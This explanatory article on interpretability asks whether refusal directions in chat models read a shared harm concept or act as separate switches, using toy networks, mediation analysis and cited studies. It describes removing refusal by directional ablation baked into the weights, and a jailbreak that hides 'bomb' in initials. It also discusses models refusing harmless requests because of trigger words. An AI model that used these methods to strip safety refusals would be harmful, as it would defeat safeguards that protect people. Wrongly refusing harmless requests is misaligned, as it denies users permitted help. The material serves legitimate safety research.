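# How to tell whether a behavior direction in a neural network reads a concept or works as a separate switch

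## What is a behavior direction, and what would make it a readout or a switch?

A behavior direction is a line in the internal activity of a neural network along which researchers can turn a behavior up or down. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have such directions for refusing requests, for helpfulness and for habits of style. Researchers can find one with some example prompts and a subtraction, but it is harder to say what the direction stands for. When a chatbot refuses to explain how to build a bomb, activity along its refusal direction is high. That may be because the network represents the request as harmful, or because it learned to detect the word "bomb", which went together with refusals in training. Both mechanisms can produce the same refusals on ordinary prompts.

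### Activations, the residual stream and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers (a vector) and pass it through a stack of layers. The numbers the network computes while processing a prompt are called its activations. They change with the input, unlike the network's weights, which stay fixed after training.

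Each token position has a running vector called the residual stream. A layer reads this vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. It does so twice: once with an attention module, which brings in information from other positions, and once with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on a single position. Write $x_l$ for the residual stream at the entrance to layer $l$. Then

$$x_{l+1} = x_l + \text{(what attention adds)} + \text{(what the MLP adds)}.$$

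The vector at any depth is therefore the token's embedding (its starting vector) plus the sum of everything the earlier layers have written. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that layers use to exchange information and that does no processing of its own. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can use separate parts of the space to pass different information.

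A message in this sense is usually a direction. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information identifiable across contexts, and a feature as the structure in activation space that corresponds to it. In the simplest case, the feature is a vector $f$ of length one, and the dot product $f \cdot x$ (multiply the matching entries and add up) measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation $x$. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which works well for many concepts and fails for some, and Barez and colleagues treat it as a useful approximation. Networks also seem to hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition, so the feature directions cannot all be at right angles and a change along one may slightly disturb others.

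From here on, "concept feature" means a feature that represents something about the input or the world, such as "this request would cause harm", and that several computations can use. The network's world model consists of its concept features and the relations it has learned between them. A behavior direction is identified by how the output changes when activity along that direction changes. The same direction could in principle be both a concept feature and a behavior direction.

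### Finding a direction and changing it

The usual way to find a behavior direction is to compare averages. For refusal, a researcher collects a set $H$ of harmful requests and a set $B$ of harmless ones, runs the model on all of them, and records the residual stream at one chosen layer and token position. The direction is the mean difference

$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{p \in H} x(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{p \in B} x(p).$$

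Averaging tends to cancel what varies among prompts within a set, such as topic or length, and keeps what differs between the sets. Dividing $r$ by its length gives the unit vector $\hat r$, and $\hat r \cdot x$ is the activity of $x$ along the direction.

With the vector in hand, there are two standard things to do to the network while it runs. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha r,$$

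where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Directional ablation takes away the part of the activation that lies along the direction and leaves the rest:

$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

A network with two-dimensional activations can illustrate both. Suppose two harmful prompts give the activations (5, 5) and (3, 5), and two harmless ones give (2, 0) and (0, 2). The averages are (4, 5) and (1, 1), and their difference is $r$ = (3, 4). Its length is 5, so $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8).

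| Prompt | Activation | Activity along $\hat r$ | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful 1 | (5, 5) | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) |
| Harmful 2 | (3, 5) | 5.8 | (−0.48, 0.36) |
| Harmless 1 | (2, 0) | 1.2 | (1.28, −0.96) |
| Harmless 2 | (0, 2) | 1.6 | (−0.96, 0.72) |

Before ablation, a later layer could separate the two kinds of prompt by whether their activity along $\hat r$ exceeds 4. After ablation, that activity is zero for all four prompts, and the two sets have the same average, (0.16, −0.12). Steering by adding $r$ once to the first harmless activation changes it from (2, 0) to (5, 4). Its activity along $\hat r$ is then 6.2, which is within the range of the harmful prompts, so a layer that used the threshold would treat this harmless request like a harmful one.

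The arithmetic is the same whatever the two axes represent. Suppose the first records alarming vocabulary and the second records harm. The harmful prompts in the example score higher on both, so the subtraction returns a blend of three parts vocabulary to four parts harm, which is then called the "refusal direction". The makeup of the blend depends on the prompts. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering models toward safe alternatives instead of flat refusals, subtracts harmful prompts that the model answered from harmful prompts that it refused. Both sets are harmful, so much of the harm content should cancel out, and the vector should lean toward whatever else distinguishes a refusal. Two research groups can therefore use "the refusal direction" to refer to different vectors in the same model.

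### Refusal as the main example

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied how refusal works inside 13 open chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a mean difference at every layer and at each token position between the user's instruction and the model's reply. From these many candidate vectors they kept one per model, judging them on separate prompts by how well ablation suppressed refusals, whether addition produced them, and how little ablation changed the model's output on harmless requests.

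Ablating the chosen vector at every layer and token position made the models comply with harmful requests they had previously refused. Adding it at the single layer where it had been found made them refuse harmless requests, such as one for the health benefits of yoga. The ablation can be made permanent by editing every matrix that writes to the residual stream so that it can no longer write along $\hat r$. Anyone who can download a model can do this without training it further.

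If only ablation had worked, the direction might have been one of several things that refusal needs, and if only addition had worked, it might have been one of several routes to a refusal. Together, the two results are good evidence that activity along one direction controls whether these models refuse on these prompts. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) still extracts its vector in the same way. However, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) challenge the idea of a single direction, since both found several distinct refusal directions within one model. The question of what sets a direction still arises for each of them.

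Arditi and colleagues did not claim to have answered that question. They wrote that the meaning of their directions "remains unclear" and that the vectors might represent "harm" or "danger" as easily as refusal. Their caution was justified because they selected vectors for how well they controlled the output, without testing what activates them in normal use. Cutting the wire to a fire bell silences the bell whether the wire comes from a smoke detector or a timer. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) likewise distinguishes how easily refusal can be removed from what the refusal decision depends on. Barez and colleagues warn that steering in general has a similar limit. An added vector may change several features at once, or produce the behavior through a pathway the network does not ordinarily use, so successful steering is evidence of causal influence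 but does not explain the mechanism.

The residual stream is a sum, so the activity along $\hat r$ at any layer comes from what earlier components have written. Counting layers from zero, the activity at the input to layer 14 is the total from 29 components: the embedding, 14 attention modules and 14 MLPs. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* identifies a small subset of such components whose outputs can be steered alone to reproduce the effect of steering the whole stream. Identifying these components shows where the signal comes from, but not what in a prompt makes them write it.

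### Two readings of the same direction

Suppose a model has a refusal direction that passes both of Arditi's tests. Activity along it could arise in two broad ways.

On one account, the refusal direction is a readout of a concept feature for harm. The network computes this feature from any relevant information, and a later component copies its strength onto the refusal direction. If $h$ is the strength of the harm feature, then $\hat r \cdot x \approx a h + b$ for some fixed numbers $a > 0$ and $b$. Suppose a user asks for a recipe that combines two household cleaners. No word in the request is alarming, but the network has learned that the mixture gives off a toxic gas, so the harm feature rises. The network uses this same feature to refuse the request, to answer "yes" when someone asks whether the mixture is dangerous, and to continue a story in which a character who mixes the two ends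 up in hospital.

On the other account, the direction is a separate switch. It still controls refusal, but the shared harm feature does not set it. In the simplest version, safety training has tied the switch to words that were common in the harmful training prompts. For example, a user might ask how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The word "kill" pushes activity along the refusal direction past the threshold and the model refuses, even though its harm feature stays low and it would answer, if asked, that stopping a program hurts nobody. The switch could instead have its own detector, which picks up many harmful requests but shares nothing with the harm feature that the rest of the network uses. Or it might be set to refuse by default until some sign of an ordinary request turns it off.

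Both pictures are plausible. Chat models refuse some harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is why benchmarks of such requests exist, and Wollschläger and colleagues mention work that attributes these refusals to shortcuts based on wording. There is also good evidence that networks represent harm as something more than wording. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell apart pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with matched sentence structure and vocabulary. The score was the chance that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe given only surface features scored 0.54. Probes on the internal activity of Falcon-Mamba, a non-transformer language model, could still separate the pairs. Across five base Mamba models, which have had no training as chatbots,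 the scores for harm ran from 0.89 to 0.99. There is therefore a concept feature for harm that a refusal direction could read, and it seems to exist before any refusal training. These results don't show that the refusal direction does read it, since a probe can find information that the network never uses for refusal.

Harmful requests tend to contain alarming words, so $h$ and a word detector will rise and fall together on most prompts. A mean difference taken over those prompts will therefore look much the same whether the direction tracks $h$ or the words. A real direction may also mix the two, with most of its signal coming from a harm feature and the rest from a few trigger words.

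The difference matters because what a network represents can change after its safety training ends. Suppose a model learns, from further training or from a document in its prompt, that a solvent it had treated as safe is poisonous. If refusal is a readout, the harm feature now responds to requests to slip the solvent into someone's drink, and the refusal direction should respond too, without new examples of refusing. Tests of concept revision examine this prediction. If refusal is a separate switch, the new knowledge may have no way to affect it, and the model could keep helping with such requests while correctly stating, when asked, that the solvent is a poison.

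## What can "separate" mean when everything is computed from the same features?

The obvious way to distinguish a readout from a free-standing switch is to say that the network computes the readout from its concept features and does not compute the switch from them. This cannot be right, because a layered network computes everything from what came before. Take any behavior direction $\hat r$ at layer $l$ and any earlier layer $k$. The activity along the direction satisfies

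$$\hat r \cdot x_l = G(x_k),$$

where $x_k$ stands for the activations at layer $k$ across all token positions so far, and $G$ for everything the layers in between do to them. If those activations contain features for harm, for French text and for the color red, then activity along the refusal direction is a function of all three. So is activity along a direction that controls whether the model answers in bullet points. "Computed from concept features" is true of every behavior direction, and therefore cannot mark out the readouts. This is the problem of universal dependence.

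Requiring that varying the harm feature changes the activity along the direction would rule out directions that don't depend on that feature, but this requirement is still too weak under the usual definition of causal dependence. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, count X as a cause of Y if varying X changes Y under at least one setting of the other variables, however strange that setting is. Features in superposition overlap slightly, so many features will pass this test for many later directions.

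Many connections inside a model do little to improve its predictions. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread), Turner, Wu and Batson trained a one-layer transformer and rewrote it as about 331 million direct connections between units such as tokens and features. Deleting the least effective 70% of them raised the model's prediction error by only about 0.01 nats, compared with an error of about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Some strong connections were accidents of compression. For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token was for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. A connection from a harm feature to a refusal direction could also be an accident of compression.

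Tracing the influences on a refusal direction does not settle the matter either. *Finding features causally upstream of refusal* calculated how activity along the refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2b-it, a small chat model, would respond to small changes at layer 5, and looked for the most influential features. For a request about how to hug a person, these included features for sexual content and domination. For a question about testing a new bacterium, they included one for infectious disease, and adding it made the model refuse and cite the danger of creating a pathogen. The paper describes its three prompts as very cherry-picked. Even if the result held for every prompt, the disease feature might increase refusal through a shared harm feature or by a route that bypasses it.

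### Right angles do not make a direction separate

One might instead call a behavior direction separate when it lies at a right angle to the concept feature. But suppose a component measures the strength of a harm feature $f$ and writes that amount along $\hat r$:

$$x' = x + (f \cdot x)\,\hat r.$$

Then $\hat r \cdot x' = \hat r \cdot x + f \cdot x$, whatever the angle between $f$ and $\hat r$. If $\hat r \cdot x = 0$, the new activity along $\hat r$ equals the harm feature's strength, even if $f$ and $\hat r$ are perpendicular.

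Real models often have this geometry. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model whose harm directions for different languages nearly coincide in the middle layers, with cosines of 0.90 to 0.95 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). The change in the residual stream that accompanies refusal has a cosine of at most 0.10 with the harm direction at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.10 between the refusal direction and a moral-judgment direction in the chat model OLMo-3, but cautioned that such a low cosine does not rule out that refusal reads some of the moral content.

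Perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate either. Wollschläger and colleagues constructed a refusal direction perpendicular to the usual mean-difference direction, and found that ablating either one weakened the other in later layers. They therefore proposed a stricter condition, called representational independence, which requires that ablating one direction leave the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer, and vice versa. This condition defines "separate" exactly and works well for comparing two refusal directions, but it is less useful for identifying readouts. A readout violates it, because removing the concept changes the activations' cosine with the readout direction, but so does any pair of directions that interact by accident.

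What matters, then, is the route by which information about harm reaches the refusal direction. Four small networks make the possible routes explicit.

### Networks A, B, C and D

Let H be the network's shared harm feature, which is 1 when the network represents a request as harmful and 0 otherwise. Let W be 1 when the wording is alarming and 0 otherwise. In all four networks, H is accurate on the prompts below, and the judgment output, the answer to "is this request harmful?", always equals H. The networks differ only in what determines whether they refuse.

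- Network A refuses if H is 1. Its refusal direction is a readout.
- Network B refuses if W is 1. Its refusal direction is a free-standing switch that responds to surface cues.
- Network C refuses if either H or W is 1.
- Network D refuses if a private harm detector, P, is 1. The network computes P from lower-level input and not through H, and nothing but refusal uses it.

Each network now receives 1,000 prompts, 500 harmful and 500 harmless. Alarming words appear in 475 of the harmful prompts and 25 of the harmless ones.

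| Kind of prompt | Prompts | A refuses | B refuses | C refuses | D refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, alarming wording | 475 | 475 | 475 | 475 | 475 |
| Harmful, plain wording | 25 | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Harmless, alarming wording | 25 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| Harmless, plain wording | 475 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 525 | 500 |

A, B and D refuse equally often, and C refuses only 25 more prompts. Of the 1,000 prompts, A and D agree on all of them, and A and B agree on 950 even though they share no cause of refusal. An auditor who draws 20 prompts at random has a better than one in three chance of seeing no difference between A and B, and about a 60% chance of seeing none between A and C.

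The standard methods for finding a behavior direction succeed in all four networks. The mean difference in refusal activity between harmful and harmless prompts is 1 in A and D, 0.95 in C and 0.90 in B. Ablating the refusal direction makes all four comply, and adding it makes them all refuse.

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee to this last kind of test. In five chat models, 120 to 200 live interventions were enough to certify, with an error rate of at most 5%, that removing a single direction stops the model from refusing more than 90% of harmful requests. Networks A to D would all receive this certificate, so it cannot distinguish between them.

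Different mechanisms can produce the same behavior even without a contrived example. He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to report whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that reliably carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

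Some evidence suggests that wording affects refusal in real chat models, as it does in B and C. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, appended a harm word to unrelated requests. On 130 prompts that all eight of their models had answered, the extra word raised refusal by 10 to 49 percentage points. In harmless prompts that a model refused, they also replaced one content word with a synonym that had no harmful association. Refusal fell by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an inert word changed it by at most 2 points.

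These effects are large, but they do not show that wording bypasses H. When Zhang and colleagues added the most potent words to harmless prompts for one of the models, the model treated the added word as part of the request in 98.6% of the resulting refusals. The added word may have changed what the model took the user to be asking for, and so raised H. In that case, a network like A would also refuse. A researcher would have to measure H along with refusal to decide between the two explanations.

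### Four questions to ask of each network

The four criteria can now take a definite form. Each has a one-sentence statement and a question about the example networks.

1. Causal dependence: a behavior direction depends on a concept feature if changing that feature inside the network, with the prompt held fixed, changes the activity along the direction. Does changing H change refusal?
2. Counterfactual generalization: a behavior direction follows a concept if it still responds correctly where the usual cues and the concept come apart, and where the network has revised the concept. Does refusal follow harm when wording and harm disagree, or after a revision of H?
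3. Dissociation under ablation: two abilities dissociate if one kind of damage removes the first and spares the second, and another kind does the reverse. Can a researcher damage refusal alone, and judgment alone?
4. Modularity: a behavior has a module of its own if developers can change how it works, by editing or further training, while everything else goes on working as before. Can they modify refusal alone, and judgment alone?

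Causal dependence and counterfactual generalization concern what sets the refusal direction, while dissociation and modularity concern what happens to refusal and judgment when someone interferes with one of them. In network A, for example, ablating the refusal direction removes refusal but leaves judgment intact, even though refusal is a readout, because H still reaches the judgment output.

Networks A, B and C are the easiest to tell apart. Wording and harm disagree in only 50 of the 1,000 prompts. Of those, A refuses the 25 harmful ones, B refuses the 25 harmless ones, and C refuses all 50. A test set of only such prompts would distinguish the three within a few trials, but it would not distinguish A from D.

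### Why D is the hard case

D behaves exactly as it should and has no link from the shared concept to refusal. Let $u$ stand for the lower-level features from which the network works out whether a request is harmful. The two networks are then

$$\text{A: } H = f(u),\quad R = H \qquad\qquad \text{D: } H = f(u),\quad P = g(u),\quad R = P,$$

where $R$ is refusal and $f(u) = g(u)$ on all 1,000 prompts. Refusal depends on $u$ in both. In D, H and refusal agree because they have a common source, much as two thermometers in one room agree. Warming one of them in the hand does nothing to the other.

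Because $f$ and $g$ give the same answers on these prompts, the replies cannot distinguish A from D, however many times we test them. He and colleagues proved that, in general, an experiment can certify a claim about a mechanism only if its outcomes would distinguish that mechanism from the ones for which the claim is false. They also built two small networks whose outputs follow identical laws at a fixed delay, so observing inputs and outputs at that delay gives no evidence about which network is which, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

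A probe alone cannot show whether refusal depends on H. In network D, a probe could recover H perfectly, and H would match refusal on every prompt, even though H affects the judgment output but not refusal. Geiger and colleagues describe a toy network with the same problem. It adds three numbers. One hidden unit holds the sum of the first two, another holds the third number, and a further unit holds the total. A probe on the first unit recovers the partial sum without error, but altering that unit doesn't change the answer, because the output uses only the unit that holds the total.

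An interchange intervention shows the difference by running the network on a harmless prompt while replacing the value of H with the value it had on a harmful one. The judgment changes to "harmful" in both A and D, but the network refuses in A and still answers in D.

Concept revision, as in the earlier case of the poisonous solvent, can also expose D, but less reliably. If the new knowledge raises H from 0 to 1 on ten plainly worded requests, A refuses all ten, while D answers all ten as long as $g$ has not changed. But the new knowledge might also change a feature for toxic substances in $u$. Because the private detector also uses $u$, P could rise along with H, and D would then pass the test.

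So calling a direction "separate" requires naming the concept it is separate from. D's refusal direction is separate from the shared harm feature, but it may still be a readout of narrower features for poisons or weapons. Although P tracks harm well, whether it means harm depends on one's theory of what makes an internal state mean something.

A network might learn harm twice during ordinary training. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that such training tends to split the information behind a single concept into disconnected pieces, so that several mechanisms do work that one reusable representation could have done. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) lists encoding the same regularity in several places as one symptom of this splitting, and connects a network's internal organization with how well it can adapt later.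 This fits D, whose two detectors can drift apart when only one of them learns something new. However, the hypothesis came from observations in neuroevolution and artificial life, so it makes a private harm detector plausible in a chat model but doesn't show that any chat model has one.

The order in which the directions formed is also compatible with D. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson found that directions for moral content had settled by the end of pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The final refusal direction had a cosine of only 0.155 with its nearest precursor from that stage. Later training therefore built the refusal direction largely from scratch, after the model already had moral concepts. It could have connected the new direction to an existing harm feature, as in A, or built a second detector, as in D.

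The examples label H and P, but a researcher studying a real network has to find such features, and a good causal score does not guarantee that they are labeled correctly. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on logical functions and searched them exhaustively for explanations. In a network that computes "one or the other but not both", two incompatible algorithms each achieved a perfect score under interchange interventions, and each fitted in several places. Larger networks may allow fewer incompatible explanations, but D shows how the mistake could happen. Someone who searches for a harm feature that controls refusal will find P, which tracks harm perfectly and passes the causal test, and will conclude that D is a readout like A. Checking the judgment output during the same intervention exposes the error, because that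 output changes when the shared feature H is changed but not when P is.

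## Does changing the concept inside the network change the behavior direction?

The first criterion, causal dependence, requires the refusal direction to respond when the harm feature changes and the prompt stays the same. Network A passes and network D fails. In a real model, it is hard to find the right feature and to change it without disturbing the others.

### Swapping a feature between two prompts

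An interchange intervention runs the network on one input, the base, and replaces some of its internal activity with activity from another input, the source. Geiger and colleagues again use the addition of three numbers. The network answers 6 on the base (1, 2, 3), and the first two numbers of the source (4, 5, 6) sum to 9. If some internal location holds the sum of the first two numbers and the output uses it, copying that location's activity from source to base must produce 9 + 3 = 12. The same kind of prediction must hold for every pair of inputs.

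For a single concept feature with unit vector $f$, the swap is

$$x' = x_{\text{base}} + (f \cdot x_{\text{source}} - f \cdot x_{\text{base}})\, f.$$

Swapping one feature is steering with the strength set so that the feature takes a value it had on some prompt. The part of the activation perpendicular to $f$ stays the same. To swap several features at once, a researcher exchanges the part of the activation in the subspace those features span.

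The two-dimensional example from the first section shows how to measure each feature's share of a difference along the refusal direction. The harmless prompt had the activation (2, 0) and the harmful prompt (5, 5), with alarming vocabulary on the first axis and harm on the second. Suppose these are features at an early layer, and later layers set the activity along the refusal direction to 0.6 times vocabulary plus 0.8 times harm. The prompts then score 1.2 and 7.0, a difference of 5.8. Changing only the harmless prompt's harm value to 5 gives (2, 5) and raises its score from 1.2 to 5.2. Changing only its vocabulary value to 5 gives (5, 0) and raises its score to 3.0. Harm therefore accounts for 4.0 of the 5.8 points, or 69%, and vocabulary for the remaining 31%.

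If the model refuses whenever the score exceeds 4, the harm swap alone causes a refusal, but the vocabulary swap alone does not. Harm would account for 69% of the signal but all of the decision on this pair. Studies that measure activity along a direction and studies that count refusals can therefore report different shares for a concept even when the mechanism is the same.

The researcher also has to make the swap at an earlier layer than the one where they measure the refusal direction, so that the layers in between can respond to it. If they did both at the same layer, they would only be measuring how much the two directions overlap.

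### Total, direct and indirect effects

In the example the shares add up to 100% because the score is a weighted sum. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gave definitions that also work when the score is not a weighted sum. He illustrates them with a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease being treated. The total effect is what happens when patients receive the drug. The direct effect is what would happen if they received the drug but took only as much aspirin as they would have taken without it. The indirect effect is what would happen if they did not receive the drug but took as much aspirin as it would have led them to take.

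In the case of refusal, the prompt plays the part of the drug and the harm feature plays the part of the aspirin. Write $R(p, h)$ for the network's refusal on prompt $p$ when an experimenter holds the harm feature at $h$. Let $p_0$ be a harmless prompt, $p_1$ a harmful one, and $h_0$ and $h_1$ the values the feature takes on them naturally. Then

$$\text{total} = R(p_1, h_1) - R(p_0, h_0),$$
$$\text{indirect} = R(p_0, h_1) - R(p_0, h_0),$$
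$$\text{direct} = R(p_1, h_0) - R(p_0, h_0).$$

An interchange intervention on the harmless prompt measures the indirect effect, which is the share of the difference between the prompts that the harm feature can produce alone.

In medicine these quantities are hard to measure because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug, but a network can process the same prompt any number of times. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues used this to study gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). After "The nurse said that", the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to 13.1, a total effect of roughly a 93-fold increase. They then swapped individual components, and in a related test with pronouns, swapping the attention weights of 10 of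 the 144 attention heads in the small GPT-2 had as much effect as swapping all of them.

To apply the definitions to networks A to D, we pair each of the 500 harmful prompts with a harmless one. We pair the 475 harmful prompts that have alarming wording with the 475 plainly worded harmless prompts, and the 25 plainly worded harmful prompts with the 25 harmless prompts that have alarming wording. The table gives the average effects on refusal. Its last column gives the share of harmful prompts that the network stops refusing when we set H to its value on the paired harmless prompt.

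| Network | Total | Indirect (through H) | Direct (around H) | Refusals lost when H is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

Every one of these swaps changes the judgment output in all four networks, so the swaps do alter H. The zeros for B and D therefore mean that refusal does not depend on H. Because the zeros are the same in both cases, this test cannot distinguish a word detector from an accurate private harm detector.

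In C, the indirect and direct effects add up to almost twice the total because either cause is enough for a refusal, so each appears to account for nearly the whole effect when tested alone. Pearl proved that the total still equals the direct effect plus the refusals lost when H is removed (0.90 + 0.05 for C). Someone who only adds harm to harmless prompts would therefore mistake C for a readout like A, while someone who only removes harm from harmful prompts would group it with B and D. A network that refused only when H and some second condition were both present could show the opposite pattern, with a large effect from removing H and none from adding it.

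In real models, direct and indirect effects sometimes nearly add up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues found this for the effects of gender on GPT-2's predictions, which surprised them because the network is nonlinear. Refusal may have more backup causes than pronoun choice does, so both swaps are worth running.

### Tracing the refusal signal backwards in Gemma

*Finding features causally upstream of refusal*, the study of Gemma-2-2b-it from the previous section, searches for candidate harm features by using a gradient to work backwards from the refusal direction. Let $M = \hat r \cdot x_{15}$ be the activity along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. The gradient $g$ of $M$ with respect to the activations at layer 5 gives the change in those activations that raises $M$ fastest. The candidate features come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns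 to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions respond to a recognizable topic. The score of a direction $d_i$ is $d_i \cdot g$, so a score of 0.5 means a small addition along $d_i$ raises $M$ by half the size of the addition.

The researchers wrote three requests that they expected to fall near the border between answering and refusing. The model answered all three. They then added some of the highest-scoring features, only at the prompt positions and usually at the maximum strength each reaches on ordinary text.

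| Request | High-scoring features | How the model refused after steering |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for hugging a person | Sexual content, sexual violence, domination | With "sexual content", it declined to write explicit material |
| A lab test of a new bacterium | Death, infectious disease, apocalypse | With "infectious disease", it warned of a dangerous pathogen |
| Getting a client to transfer payment for a service | Danger, scams, hiding, fakery | With "scam", it declined to explain how to cheat people |

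For the hugging request, features for greetings, farewells and social gestures had the most negative scores, so they pushed against refusal. Randomly chosen features had a smaller effect on $M$.

In these refusals, the added feature seems to have changed how the model represented the topic of the request, which then raised the refusal signal. If so, the signal depends on content. The wording of the refusals is weak evidence for this, and the measured rise in $M$ is better evidence. One reader of the study objected that a model may select refusal first and generate a reason afterwards. Adding a scam feature would put scams into the explanation in either case.

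A high score also does not show that a feature was active on the original prompt, because the gradient measures only how sensitive $M$ is to the feature. For example, an ordinary request for advice on hugging may not activate a feature for sexual content. Estimating a feature's actual contribution requires multiplying the sensitivity by the feature's activity on that prompt. Gradients are also of little use on prompts that the model firmly refuses, where a little more harm may make no difference. The researchers used borderline requests for this reason. However, they chose layer 5 arbitrarily and summed the scores across token positions. The results are good evidence that such routes to refusal exist in this model, but three hand-picked requests cannot show how often the model uses them.

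*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yeo, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) supports the link from harm to refusal with more prompts. The researchers collected the features that mattered most for refusing each of seven kinds of harmful request, in a Gemma-2 and a Llama-3.1 model. They classed features that appeared for all seven kinds as refusal features and the more specific ones as harm features. When they set the harm features to −3 times their usual activity, the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt fell by 48% in Gemma and 51% in Llama. With 100 times as many randomly chosen features, it fell by 5% and 19%.

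So suppressing the harm features removed about half of the refusal features' activity. This does not establish that the refusal direction is a readout, for two reasons. Setting a feature to −3 times its usual value gives it a value it would not have on a real prompt, unlike an interchange. More importantly, Yeo and colleagues chose all their candidates from the features most closely aligned with the refusal direction. These could easily include a private detector such as P in network D, and the test measured only refusal features and the probability of the first word of a refusal, not the model's judgment of the request.

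The gradient method also turned up a cause other than harm. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found that an early feature for grammatical commands feeds the refusal signal in the same Gemma model. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse harmful requests that were not phrased as commands, but had a weaker effect on harmless requests. They compare the mechanism to a soft AND-gate, in which harmful content and command form each contribute to a refusal. A direction like this depends on harm, but a harmful request in an unusual grammatical form may still fall short of the threshold for refusal.

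### Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku

A gradient shows what could push a model into refusing, but Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to find out what actually did so on particular prompts. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, built from 30 million features, most of which are inactive on any one prompt. For each prompt, they corrected the substitute's errors and kept the original model's attention patterns. They could then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and show these contributions in an attribution graph, a network of arrows from the prompt to the next word. Because the graph describes the substitute, they tested its main links by suppressing or activating features in Haiku itself.

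When a user asks how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for bombs and weapons. Together with the word "make", these activate features for making a bomb, which then activate features for requests about dangerous weapons. Those activate a general group of features for harmful requests, which promotes "I", the word Haiku usually starts a refusal with.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimated connections that hold across prompts. They found that features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, feed into a general "harmful request" feature. The specific features respond mostly to text like that in pretraining data. The general features respond to many sorts of harm, typically when a user in a chat asks for something harmful. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. These findings suggested to them that pretraining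 teaches the model many separate kinds of harm, and that later training connects these to a general feature that triggers refusal.

If that is right, refusal in Haiku draws on the model's existing knowledge of dangers. It is less clear whether the general feature is the shared harm feature H. Since it responds mainly to harmful requests in chats, it could instead be a private detector like the one in network D, with inputs from several narrower concepts. To help decide, researchers could change the feature and check whether the model's judgments of harm change too.

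One of their experiments comes close to meeting the criterion defined here. The researchers hid the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words and asked Haiku how to make one. Haiku spelled out the word and started to comply. At that point, features related to bombs and features for a request for instructions were active, but they had not combined into a feature for making a bomb. Without changing the text, the researchers then activated a "make a bomb" feature at the token where Haiku had written the word, and the "harmful request" features became active. They had to use ten times the strength that the feature reached later in the reply, so the experiment shows that the connection exists but not how strong it is at normal levels.

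### A default that a concept turns off

Haiku also declines some questions because it lacks the answer, but this kind of refusal is on by default. Its "can't answer" features receive input from features that are active in practically any chat, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If a user asks which sport Michael Batkin plays, Haiku replies that it cannot find a sports figure of that name. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and Haiku answers "basketball".

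Artificially activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a sport, apparently at random. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it express uncertainty. The "can't answer" features therefore depend on a concept, which inhibits them. A default response need not be a separate switch in this report's sense if a shared concept feature controls when it operates.

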